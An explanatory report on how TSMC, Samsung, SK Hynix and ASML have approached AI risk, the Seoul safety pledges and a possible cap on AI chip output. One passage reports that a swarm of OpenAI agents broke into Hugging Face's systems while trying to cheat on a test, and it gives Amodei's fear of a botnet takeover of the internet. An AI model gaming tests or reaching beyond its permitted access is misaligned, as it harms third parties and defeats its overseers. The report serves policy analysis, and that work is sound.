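# What TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML have said about AI risk, AI regulation and limits on chip supply

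## The four companies and what a cap on AI chip output would ask of them

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train or run AI models, such as one of Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Nvidia and Google design these chips and leave the manufacturing to others, mainly four companies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors, SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics of South Korea make most of the specialised memory that goes beside them, and ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines that print the circuits on both.

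Chip manufacturing is an obvious place for governments to limit the growth of AI, if they ever decided to, because a few companies control so much of the supply. A limit would need the agreement of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where the chip companies are big enough that ministers might listen to them. So it matters what the heads of these companies think about danger from AI, laws to regulate it, and a limit on what they make.

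### From ASML's machine to a finished accelerator

An accelerator begins as a wafer, a blank disc of silicon. A lithography machine shines patterned light onto it, layer by layer, and other machines etch and fill the pattern until the wafer holds many copies of the same processor. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). Newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which has a much shorter wavelength and draws finer features. Tom's Hardware calls ASML the only supplier of EUV machines. In DUV, ASML competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan. One current EUV model exposes 230 wafers an hour, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. The company sold 535 systems of all kinds that year.

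TSMC uses these machines to manufacture chips that other companies design, a business known as foundry work. The research firm TrendForce put its share of foundry revenue at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung, which runs a foundry as well as its memory business, had 5.9%, and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover all foundry work, including chips for phones and cars. TSMC's share of accelerators alone is probably higher, because much of the rest of the market consists of older and simpler chips.

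The processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor. Three companies supply nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50%, Samsung's at 33% and that of the American firm Micron at 18%, in rounded figures. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%.

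Samsung may already have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM sales. The investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix sold $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein inferred those numbers from regional export statistics, so they are rougher than a company's accounts. Whichever firm leads, the two together hold about four-fifths of the market.

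Makers of both processors and memory rely on ASML's lithography machines. By April 2026, memory makers accounted for most of ASML's revenue, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

The last step is packaging, which joins the processor and its memory stacks into one unit. TSMC sells this service under the name CoWoS, so a customer can buy both the processor and its packaging from TSMC. TSMC also uses a wider definition of its market, which includes packaging, testing, mask-making and the factories of companies that make their own non-memory chips. By that definition, TSMC put its share at 40% in 2025, up from 34% the year before. This share is lower than TrendForce's figure because TSMC's definition covers a much larger market.

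### A limit on the total, or a limit on the buyers

An output cap is an agreed limit on how many accelerators, or how much computing capacity, companies may manufacture in a period, regardless of who buys them. An export control restricts who may receive a product without limiting total production.

Suppose the world's factories can make 10 million accelerators a year, but country A wants 7 million, country B wants 4 million and country C wants 3 million, for a total of 14 million. The table gives one possible outcome under each rule, in millions of chips.

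| Rule | Country A | Country B | Country C | Total made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Export control barring sales to C | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Output cap of 7 million | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 7 |

The export control leaves total output unchanged, because A and B buy the 2 million chips that C can no longer have. The cap cuts output by 3 million chips, but it doesn't determine how many of the remaining 7 million each buyer gets.

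The example assumes that demand exceeds supply, which is currently true according to the ASML statement that heise online quoted. If demand were weaker, the difference between an export control and a cap would be less clear. For example, if A and B wanted only 8 million chips, barring sales to C would also cut production to 8 million until demand recovered. Controls on manufacturing equipment also make the difference less clear, because a country that cannot buy the machines will build fewer factories. Still, a company can respond to an export control by finding other customers, which would not help it under a cap. All four companies have long experience of export controls, but that experience is only indirect evidence of how they would respond to a cap.

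A cap on the number of chips would still let computing capacity grow as chips improve. If next year's chips do twice the work of this year's, 7 million of them equal 14 million of the old ones. A cap on total computing capacity would prevent this, but it would require an agreed way to measure how powerful each chip is.

A cap would require TSMC to turn away some accelerator orders while filling others. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers. High-performance computing brought in 58% of its revenue and smartphones 29%, but the high-performance computing category includes PCs, game consoles and network chips as well as accelerators. Someone would have to separate the accelerators from the rest, though TSMC would know what it was making because it works from each customer's design. TSMC would lose orders on its best production lines. 蘇 (2026) reports in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*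 that processors for AI servers helped keep its 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines full in the second quarter of 2026.

SK Hynix and Samsung would face a narrower limit, a quota on HBM or on the share of it that goes into accelerators. Their factories need not stand idle. When SK Hynix had trouble getting customers to approve its newest HBM in 2026, it moved part of its capacity to ordinary server memory and low-power memory, according to a TrendForce analysis reported by 권. A government could cite that episode if a memory maker argued that it had no other use for its production lines.

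ASML makes no accelerators, so a cap on AI chips would affect it through its customers, who would order fewer machines. A cap on machines would also limit AI chip output, but slowly, because machines already installed would keep printing wafers. It would restrict other chips too, since the same machine can print a phone chip or an accelerator. ASML reported an order backlog of €38.8 billion for 2025, and it would stand to lose those orders first.

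None of the companies could make a cap binding by itself. The governments of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where the companies are based, would have to accept the cap and enforce it on companies in their territory. The United States would also be involved, because Micron is based there and TSMC has factories in Arizona.

None of the four companies is Japanese, so for now their leaders' statements are not good evidence of what the Japanese government would accept. Japanese firms supply chipmakers with materials and equipment, and TSMC has a majority-owned subsidiary in Kumamoto. Its first factory there makes less advanced chips. A second is under construction, and TSMC plans to use its 3-nanometre process there, citing demand from AI. Once that plant is running, Japan will have advanced chip production to police.

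### Who speaks for each company

C.C. Wei is both chairman and chief executive of TSMC, so no one at the company holds a higher office. Y.J. Mii, who rose through research and development, became executive vice president and co-chief operating officer in 2024. He speaks with more authority on what the company can build than on what it wants from governments. The company's official spokesperson is its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang. A development fund under Taiwan's cabinet holds 6.38% of the shares and a seat on the board, according to TSMC.

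Samsung's best-known voice is Lee Jae-yong, who leads the founding family and became executive chairman in 2022. The company's two chief executives are Jun Young-hyun, who runs the chip division, and Roh Tae-moon, who runs phones and other devices. Both kept their posts in the reshuffle of 20 November 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung opts for leadership stability in annual postings reshuffle amid record earnings* (2026). Jun has handed direct control of the memory business to Hwang Sang-joon, who previously led memory development, and will concentrate on the foundry and other future businesses, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 사장 승진 3명 모두 DS…메모리 수장에 황상준*.

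A Samsung executive who talks about AI may well be talking about phones. Jun and Hwang are the people to listen to on the supply of AI chips, and their division now earns nearly all of Samsung's operating profit. Nam (2026) reports in *Samsung Electronics names new heads of memory, mobile businesses* that chips brought in 106.5 trillion won of the company's 107.44 trillion won operating profit in the third quarter of 2026.

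Kwak Noh-jung has been chief executive of SK Hynix since March 2022, and its conglomerate, SK Group, kept him in the post in its reshuffle of 30 October 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK Group reshuffles energy leadership*). In September the group moved three of its vice chairmen to SK Hynix, a concentration of senior people that Moon (2026) calls unusual in *SK moves 3 vice chairs to SK hynix*. More executives may therefore speak publicly for the company alongside Kwak than before.

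Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, speaks most widely, though, and in several capacities. The group sells memory to AI companies, runs a telecoms business with a new AI data centre unit, and has an energy business that hopes to supply power. In June 2026 Chey's group announced a plan for 15 gigawatts of AI data centres across South Korea, according to 박 and 권 (2026), in *SK그룹, 4년 만에 세 자릿수 임원 인사…리밸런싱 넘어 '성장 모드'[종합]*. SK is therefore a buyer of accelerators as well as a supplier to the companies that make them. Chey also took over the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry in 2021 and began a second three-year term there in 2024. When he asks for lighter regulation on the chamber's behalf, he is stating a position for Korean business at large, not SK Hynix policy. His remarks about memory supply, however, should be read as SK Hynix's position rather than the chamber's.

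Christophe Fouquet is ASML's president, chief executive and chair of the board of management. ASML has invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral and holds about 11% of it, according to ASML's *Strategic report*. When Fouquet talks about AI rules that would affect Mistral, he therefore speaks for one of its shareholders as well as for a maker of chipmaking machines.

### Three subjects under one name

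When these executives talk about AI and risk, they can mean three things. The first is harm from the models themselves, such as a system that helps a criminal build a weapon or one that its developers can no longer control. This is what people who work on AI safety mean by risk. Chief financial officers more often mean business risk, above all the chance that demand for AI collapses after the company has paid for new factories. The third is political risk to supply, such as tariffs, export controls or a war over Taiwan.

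Company documents often mix political risk with business risk, and it is easy to mistake either for risk from AI itself. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC warns that trade conflict and protectionism threaten demand for electronics. This is both a political and a business risk, and has nothing to do with what AI models might do. In the same report, TSMC forecasts growth in server shipments "driven by the intensifying AI arms race". It uses that phrase to explain why it expects more orders, whereas people who fear advanced AI use it to describe a danger.

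Energy is an awkward fit among the three. Fouquet writes that electricity supply is not growing fast enough for leading AI models, and that emissions from making chips could quadruple by 2030 unless the industry acts. This is a real concern about harm from the growth of AI, and a cap would presumably help. But the harm comes from power stations and factories, so an executive could worry a lot about it without thinking that a model might be dangerous.

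### How much a statement is worth

Fouquet's remarks on energy also illustrate how to weigh an executive's statements. He gives specific figures: the energy an EUV machine uses per wafer pass has fallen by 57% since 2018, and ASML wants a further 30–40% reduction over the next five to ten years. The remarks appear in an annual report, where misleading investors can have legal consequences. Environmental and social measures make up 20% of the leadership's long-term incentive plan, so managers have money at stake. Outsiders can also check later whether the machines improved. By contrast, his comment in ASML's *In conversation with our CEO, Christophe Fouquet* that the shift to AI brings wide opportunities for the industry, for society and for ASML is too vague to check.

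The same tests apply to statements on AI safety, regulation and supply. A promise to refuse a certain kind of order counts for more than a promise to be responsible. The audience matters because it shapes what the speaker has reason to say. Shareholders want to hear about growth, ministers want to hear about jobs, and guests at an AI summit expect some words about safety. A statement deserves extra weight if it displeases its audience or loses the speaker sales. What a company does afterwards counts for most. If it calls for restraint and then sells whatever it lawfully can, its sales are the better guide to what it would do under a cap. But obeying a law proves little about belief, because a chipmaker that stops shipping to a banned customer may have wanted to stop or may only have wanted to avoid a fine.

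Often there is no statement to weigh, and silence is harder to interpret. It is informative when a person had both an occasion and a reason to speak. TSMC chairman Wei's letter to shareholders for 2025 was such an occasion. In it he discusses AI at length, but only as a source of demand, and describes the company's "biggest responsibility" as giving customers the most advanced technology and the capacity they need. We can fairly conclude that Wei did not think shareholders needed to hear about harm from AI models that year.

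Wei may still think AI poses some danger. TSMC promises never to compete with its customers, and three quarters of its revenue comes from North American ones, so it has good reason not to lecture them about their products. Executives may raise worries privately with officials, and the English-language press often doesn't report remarks made in Korean, Mandarin or Dutch. Silence about a cap on output is not evidence of either opposition or consent. A chief executive whom nobody has asked about a cap has little reason to bring it up, since doing so could unsettle customers and investors.

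## Signed pledges and published AI policies

Samsung is the only one of the four companies to have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that AI developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised, among other things, to stop work on a model if they cannot control its risks. Samsung also makes HBM, which raises the question of whether it would agree to withhold chips for similar reasons.

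The host governments, Britain and South Korea, announced the pledge on the summit's opening day. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists 16 signatories, most of them AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML are not on the list. On 7 February 2025, the UK government added more names to the pledge's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to 20.

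### The promise to stop, and its conditions

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which consists of a preamble and eight numbered clauses. In the preamble, the companies commit to publishing a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework explains how a company measures severe risks from its AI and what it does when they get too high. Most of the clauses describe what the framework should cover.

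Under Clause I, signatories promise to assess the risks of their models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also consider the results of outside evaluations where appropriate, including any by their home governments.

In clause II they promise to set thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. A developer might decide, for example, that it could not accept a model that gives a beginner working help with a biological weapon. The company should take advice on its thresholds from "trusted actors", explain how it chose them, and keep track of how close its models are to reaching them. Clause III covers the measures that keep a model below the thresholds, such as changing how it behaves or guarding the weights of an unreleased model. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model,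 and anyone who steals them can run it.)

In Clause IV, signatories promise to develop and deploy a model further only if they assess that the remaining risk stays below their thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve that, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Under the other four clauses, signatories will keep investing in their ability to do all this (V) and assign named roles and enough resources to the work (VI). They will report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit (VII). They will explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing their models and checking their compliance (VIII).

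The pledge sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. The company also makes every judgement that clause IV depends on, since it sets the thresholds, assesses the model and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It can change its approach later if it publicly explains why. Despite these serious weaknesses, clause IV is worth more than a general promise to be responsible, because it describes a situation in which the company would give up a product. Outsiders can also hold the company to its thresholds if it has written them down clearly.

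### No clause covers the sale of chips

The signatories undertake to develop and deploy "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly. The text defines frontier AI as highly capable, general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and at least match the most advanced models. A rack of accelerators does not fit this definition, even though people in the industry call it a system, because it can do none of those tasks until someone runs a model on it. A stack of HBM fits even less well, since it is only one component of an accelerator.

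The preamble also lists good practices, and hardware sales are not among them either. The practices include red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find their faults), protecting model weights from theft and helping users recognise AI-made images and sound. They also include developing and deploying frontier AI to help with the world's greatest challenges, so the companies promised to keep building as well as to stop in extreme cases.

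Clause IV would require Samsung to shelve a frontier model it had trained if the model could help a terrorist make a toxin, Samsung's engineers could not remove that ability, and the risk was above the company's threshold. Samsung could still ship HBM for other companies' accelerators. If another developer trained such a model on accelerators containing Samsung's memory, the clause would bind that developer, if it had signed, but Samsung would have no duty to act.

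Nvidia's response to the pledge supports the reading that it covers only AI models. Nvidia sells far more AI hardware than AI models, yet its safety framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, rates the risk of models and sets a level of approval for each rating. A model rated MR5 needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee (Nvidia's example is its own AI ethics committee). For MR4, a business unit leader can approve. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 companies' frameworks. Nvidia's is among the few with no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting development or deployment. Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to read the pledge as covering only models, but the pledge's wording supports that reading.

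### What Samsung said in Seoul

Samsung's executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, spoke to the summit by video on 21 May 2024. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* quotes him as saying that "minimizing the misuse and maximizing the benefits of AI must be a global conversation". Lee also promised that the company would help establish international standards for safe, inclusive and sustainable technology, according to Daum's *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit*.

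According to The Asia Business Daily's *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit*, Lee cited Samsung's low-power semiconductors as part of its contribution to AI and said they had helped companies develop and provide AI services while keeping down cost and energy use. Neither that newspaper nor The Korea Times reports any remark from Lee about risk thresholds or stopping work on a dangerous model.

Lee's speech does not count for much by the tests set out earlier, because he named no product that Samsung would give up. The UK government's announcement includes comments from people connected with 13 of the 16 signatories. The three without a comment are Samsung, the South Korean internet company Naver and the French developer Mistral. Samsung's missing comment also means little, because Lee addressed the summit on the same day.

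### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

The next day Samsung also joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which is easy to confuse with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The pledge came out of the AI Global Forum, a side event of the summit. According to "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), 14 companies signed at first and Cisco joined in August 2024. Six of the original 14 were South Korean, including Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom, a sister company of SK Hynix. SK Hynix, TSMC and ASML did not sign.

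The Business Pledge is broader than the Frontier Commitments but less demanding. Its priorities are safety, innovation and inclusivity. On safety, the companies promise to adopt internal policies for finding and managing AI risks, to monitor safety incidents and to work on methods such as watermarking where appropriate. They also say they will work "in line with" several other initiatives, including the Frontier Commitments. But the Business Pledge itself has no risk thresholds, no deadline for publishing a framework and no promise to stop developing or deploying a model if its risks are too high.

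Some of its other promises favour expanding AI. The signatories commit to "sustaining our investment" in state-of-the-art models and systems, and they support governments' efforts to ensure equitable access to computing resources. The promise on access suggests that the signatories thought more people should have computing power, but it isn't a promise to oppose an output cap, because a government could still share out computing fairly under one.

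Samsung says in *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, a web page last updated on 26 June 2026, that it fulfilled its commitments under the Business Pledge, including by announcing its AI Safety Framework. The page doesn't mention the Frontier Commitments. This omission is odd because only the Frontier Commitments set the Paris summit as a deadline for publishing a framework, and Samsung announced its own in the month of that summit.

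The UK government lists Samsung as having promised to stop in extreme cases, but the pledge that Samsung cites on its own website contains no such promise. The explanation may be mundane. The Business Pledge does call for risk management policies, so whoever wrote the page may have treated the events in Seoul as a single event. Or Samsung may see itself as a company that puts AI into consumer products, in which case the Business Pledge fits it better.

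### Samsung's AI Safety Framework

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is a five-page document about on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or household appliance instead of in a data centre. One of the two processes it describes is data and model management, in which staff check the quality and privacy of training data, record where the data came from, and review each model for fairness, transparency and accountability.

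Samsung's other process is safety evaluation and red-teaming. The company tests each model against public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability. Its evaluators plan which threats to look for, design the tests, run them in an isolated environment alongside reference models, and arrange a second assessment to check whether the developers have fixed the faults. An AI Strategy Team oversees the work and updates the processes as laws change.

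This is sensible practice for a company that puts AI in phones, but it leaves out much of what the Frontier Commitments ask for.

| Clause of the Frontier Commitments | What Samsung's framework contains |
|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Benchmark tests, red-teaming and reassessment |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | None |
| III. Say how safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds | Examples of fixes, such as retraining, with no threshold to meet |
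| IV. Stop if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | None |
| V. Invest in better risk management | A promise to update processes as laws change |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Oversight by the AI Strategy Team |
| VII. Report publicly on implementation | A description of the process, without results for any model |
| VIII. Explain the part outsiders play | None |

Samsung comes nearest to promising to stop when it describes what happens after testers find a problem. Developers consider possible remedies, "such as retraining models or selecting a more safe model to deploy", and adopt the most appropriate one. That could mean dropping a model, but Samsung doesn't say when it would have to do so.

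The risks Samsung's framework lists, such as toxicity and bias, differ in kind from those in the Frontier Commitments, which call for a framework "focused on severe risks". Toxicity and bias can do real harm, but few people would halt an entire line of AI development because a phone assistant produced offensive output. Samsung's framework has no section on biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control. The 2026 web page has a slightly wider list, which includes misuse of what a model generates and "dangerous information". Samsung doesn't define "dangerous information", but it might cover instructions for making a weapon.

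Samsung may have left out severe risks because it doesn't think its models could cause them. Its summary of the data behind its generative AI describes the models as supporting functions on its devices. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Scores Perfect Marks in All AI Competitiveness Categories*, a South Korean research institute ranked Samsung first among the country's companies for AI competitiveness in September 2025, with full marks, but the leading South Korean companies were still far behind the global technology giants. The ranking used patents and academic work, so it is only indirect evidence about Samsung's models. Still, if none of Samsung's models matches the world's most advanced models, the Frontier Commitments don't apply to anything it currently makes.

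Naver, a South Korean company some way behind the leading AI developers, signed the Frontier Commitments on the same day as Samsung. METR found that Naver's framework covers loss of control and misuse for biochemical weapons, and includes conditions for halting deployment. Samsung could have written a similar framework for any frontier model it might build later.

### What reviewers made of it

People who track these frameworks have mostly treated Samsung's as a different sort of document. In March 2025, METR did not count it among the 12 published frameworks, but mentioned it in a footnote as one of two "similar documents", along with IBM's. The total was still 12 when METR revised its comparison in December 2025. On its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* web page, METR lists six signatories that had published nothing and separately notes that Samsung had published an "on-device" framework.

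*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Nvidia scored 16% and Naver 10%. The paper didn't score Samsung's framework, and it didn't name Samsung among the companies that had failed to publish one.

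*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives a harsher count, in which eight of the 20 signatories failed to keep their promise to publish a framework. The eight must include Samsung and IBM, because 12 companies had published a framework that METR recognised and only six of the others had published nothing. In February 2025 the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the original 16 signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge, and that six had earned an F. The announcement doesn't give Samsung's grade.

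The stricter count seems closer to the text of the pledge. Signatories promised a framework that focused on severe risks and set thresholds, and Samsung's document does neither. Samsung did publish a document about AI safety by the deadline, which Mistral did not. Samsung's best defence is that it had no frontier models to write thresholds for.

Samsung has since built up the organisation around the framework. Its 2026 web page describes an AI Governance Council of the AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research and the compliance team, which reports important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive. The page also describes regular safety checks and a red team. It still cites the February 2025 framework, and it gives no test results or examples of models that Samsung delayed or withdrew. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether Samsung follows the framework. The *International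 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there are no standardised external audits of whether developers comply with their frameworks, and that companies have kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

### TSMC's policy on its own use of AI

TSMC has published a two-page *Responsible AI Policy*, dated July 2026 and signed by C.C. Wei, which sets out the principles it follows "when using AI". The policy forbids TSMC to deploy systems that deliberately manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities, give them social scores, or use biometric data to track or profile them without authorisation. Before anyone uses an AI system, TSMC must decide who is responsible for its output and assess the harm it could cause. People must be able to step in when AI helps with critical decisions. A group called the AI Center of Excellence manages this, within a structure that goes up to the board.

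Some of these are firm rules, but the policy covers only the AI that TSMC uses in its own offices and factories. It bars a manager there from using software that gives staff social scores, for example, but doesn't stop TSMC from making processors for a customer who sells such software. The policy has no rule on who may buy TSMC's chips, what customers may do with them or how many TSMC should make.

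In his letter in TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*, Wei mentions "boundless opportunities" from AI and pressing challenges for the shift to low-carbon energy. As in his letter to shareholders, he says TSMC's responsibility to its customers is to supply them, so when he writes about responsible AI, he means how TSMC uses AI.

SK Hynix and ASML have weaker links to the Seoul pledges. SK Telecom signed the Business Pledge, but its signature concerns the AI it develops and offers to customers and places no duty on SK Hynix, which is a separate company. ASML holds a minority stake in Mistral, which signed the Frontier Commitments but had not published a framework when METR compiled its list. Given the size of its stake and the fact that it invested after Mistral signed, ASML bears little responsibility for the signature or the missing framework. An internal AI policy at SK Hynix or ASML would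 matter to an output cap only if it covered the memory or machines the company sells.

### Does Samsung's signature say anything about chips?

The pledge arguably applies to Samsung's chip business, because the signatory is Samsung Electronics as a whole, which makes HBM. Samsung accepted in writing that some risks from AI would be intolerable and that a company should give up a product if it cannot reduce them. It also agreed that a company should take its home government's advice, where appropriate, on where to draw the line. A South Korean minister who wanted a cap on chip supply could cite the pledge, and Samsung would find it awkward to reply that safety should never come before sales.

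The case against reading the Frontier Commitments as evidence of restraint is much stronger. The promise binds Samsung only as a developer of frontier models, which it probably isn't yet, and Samsung left the promise out when it wrote its own framework. Holding back a phone model would cost Samsung little, while limiting chips would affect the division that earns nearly all of its operating profit. A company might sincerely accept the first and still oppose the second. The Frontier Commitments should also be weighed alongside the Business Pledge, in which Samsung promised to keep investing in advanced AI.

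Under clause IV, a company stops when its own tests show that one of its models is too dangerous. Under an output cap, governments would limit how many accelerators factories could make, even if no model had failed a test. Samsung might find the cap easier to accept in one respect, because it would also bind SK Hynix and Micron, whereas a company that shelves a model alone may lose customers to its rivals. Nothing Samsung signed in Seoul shows how it would weigh that advantage against the sales it would lose under the cap.

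A promise about chips would have to be quite different. Samsung might promise, for instance, to supply no memory for accelerators that train a model above an agreed risk threshold. That would restrict who gets the memory, so it would be closer to an export control than to a cap. Samsung would also struggle to keep the promise, because its memory can pass through several companies before it reaches the developer who trains the model. The Frontier Commitments, the Business Pledge and Samsung's framework contain no such promise.

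The signature may be better evidence of how Samsung deals with its own government. South Korea co-hosted the summit, and a leading company would have been embarrassed to stay away. Samsung signed both pledges within two days and later published a document in time for the Paris summit. This suggests it will go along with a public request from Seoul when it gives up little by doing so, but a cap on its most profitable products would cost it far more.

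## What company leaders have said about danger from AI and about slowing it down

Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, talks about the future of AI more freely than the heads of TSMC, Samsung or ASML. In spring 2026 he proposed a formula for South Korea, "speed, scale and safety". He listed safety last, and he seems to use the word more narrowly than people who fear the models themselves do.

### Chey Tae-won's third S

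On 28 April 2026, Chey gave a lecture to the Korea-China Parliamentary Alliance, a cross-party group of 145 lawmakers, on how South Korea could grow while the United States and China compete over AI. Asia Business Daily's *Chey Tae-won* (2026) gives his formula as "speed, scale, and security". He presented the formula again on 28 May in a documentary on the public broadcaster KBS. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK Group chairman says most valuable people in AI era* and Financial News' *Who Will Survive in the AI Era?* (2026) both give the third word in the documentary as "safety".

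Korean has separate words for safety (*anjeon*) and the kind of security that protects data from theft (*boan*). Chey may have changed the word himself between the two speeches, or a translator may have changed it. The label "3S" fits either word. Korea JoongAng Daily uses generative AI to help translate its articles, which editors then check, so its exact English wording is weak evidence of what he said.

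According to Korea JoongAng Daily, Chey said South Korea should build the institutional groundwork for the public to use AI safely. His concern is about users, and it could cover anything from consumer protection to tests of dangerous models. In the same statement, he asked for faster technological development and larger AI infrastructure.

When safety and speed conflict, Chey seems to prefer speed. He told the lawmakers that "even if it's imperfect, you need to create it quickly" to attract people and reach a minimum scale. On KBS he argued for giving experts autonomy instead of waiting for a perfect system. Someone who feared that developers might lose control of a model would probably advise the opposite. Chey did tell the lawmakers that South Korea must guard against AI's negative effects, but the newspaper doesn't report which effects he meant.

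Chey also listed capital, electricity, GPUs and memory chips as the main bottlenecks in the AI race, and said a country's growth strategy depends on how it uses them. He was describing scarcity as something South Korea could exploit to grow. A minister who wanted a cap would have to persuade him to use it to slow AI down instead.

Chey's remarks on human-level AI are more optimistic still. He expects AI to progress from systems that answer questions to agents that act on their own decisions, and then to human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said agents will widen the gap between people who use AI well and people who don't, but AGI will narrow it. In his example, reported by Financial News, one person has an ability of 10 and another has 100, and AGI adds 1,000 to each, giving them 1,010 and 1,100. The stronger person starts out ten times as able and ends up about 9% more able.

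The sum works only if everyone gets the same help from AI, and even then the gap is still 90 points. But it shows Chey's interest in how AGI would change competition between people and between countries. When a member of the audience asked about China's technological rise, he said AGI would allow South Korea to fight back. Neither newspaper reports him discussing whether people could control such a system. The programme was about talent and careers, so he had little reason to bring it up.

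### What made C.C. Wei nervous

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, has said he is nervous about the financial risk of AI. On the company's results call in January 2026, an analyst asked whether demand for AI was real. Wei replied that he was "very nervous" about it too, because TSMC planned to invest more than $50 billion that year and careless spending would be a disaster for the company. To reassure himself, he had been asking customers, and their customers, what they were doing with the chips.

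Wei was describing a business risk, but it may still be relevant to a legal cap on chip supply. He was afraid that TSMC would build factories and then be unable to sell the chips they make, and a cap below TSMC's planned capacity would cause the same problem.

Lee Jae-yong of Samsung came closer to the subject at the Seoul summit in 2024, when he spoke of minimising misuse. Christophe Fouquet of ASML has written about AI's use of electricity. Kwak Noh-jung, SK Hynix's chief executive, has been less prominent on AI than Chey. We can't tell from this whether these men think developers should build advanced models more slowly. The head of a leading AI company gave them an obvious occasion to state their views in September 2026.

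### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on Saturday 12 September 2026. The essay itself gives only the month, but ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from that day, dates Amodei's remarks to "Saturday", and 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026) also gives the 12th. Some reports are less precise. For example, 凤凰网's *亚洲AI和芯片股周一集体下跌 软银一度暴跌13.2%* (2026) places the essay in the week before Monday 14 September. It was already Sunday in Seoul and Taipei when the Associated Press story appeared, which could explain a later date in some Asian reports.

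Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on a test. The break-in did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same disregard for limits could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

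In the first step of his plan, which Anthropic could take alone, the company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He called on governments to require the same of other leading developers. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance could be verified.

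Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their models safer. He had thought a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

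None of these steps limits how many chips anyone may manufacture. Amodei did call for tighter controls on advanced chip exports to China, as 박 (2026) reports in *AI CEO들 "속도조절" 외치는데…반도체 현장은 "물량 더 달라"*. In November, he again supported export controls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. That essay outlines possible legislation, including speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.

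So a chipmaker could have supported Amodei's call without agreeing to a cap. It would still have risked sales, because developers who build new models more slowly may need fewer accelerators. The call is therefore a useful test of the four companies, though an easier one than a cap would be.

### Support from rivals, refusal from Washington

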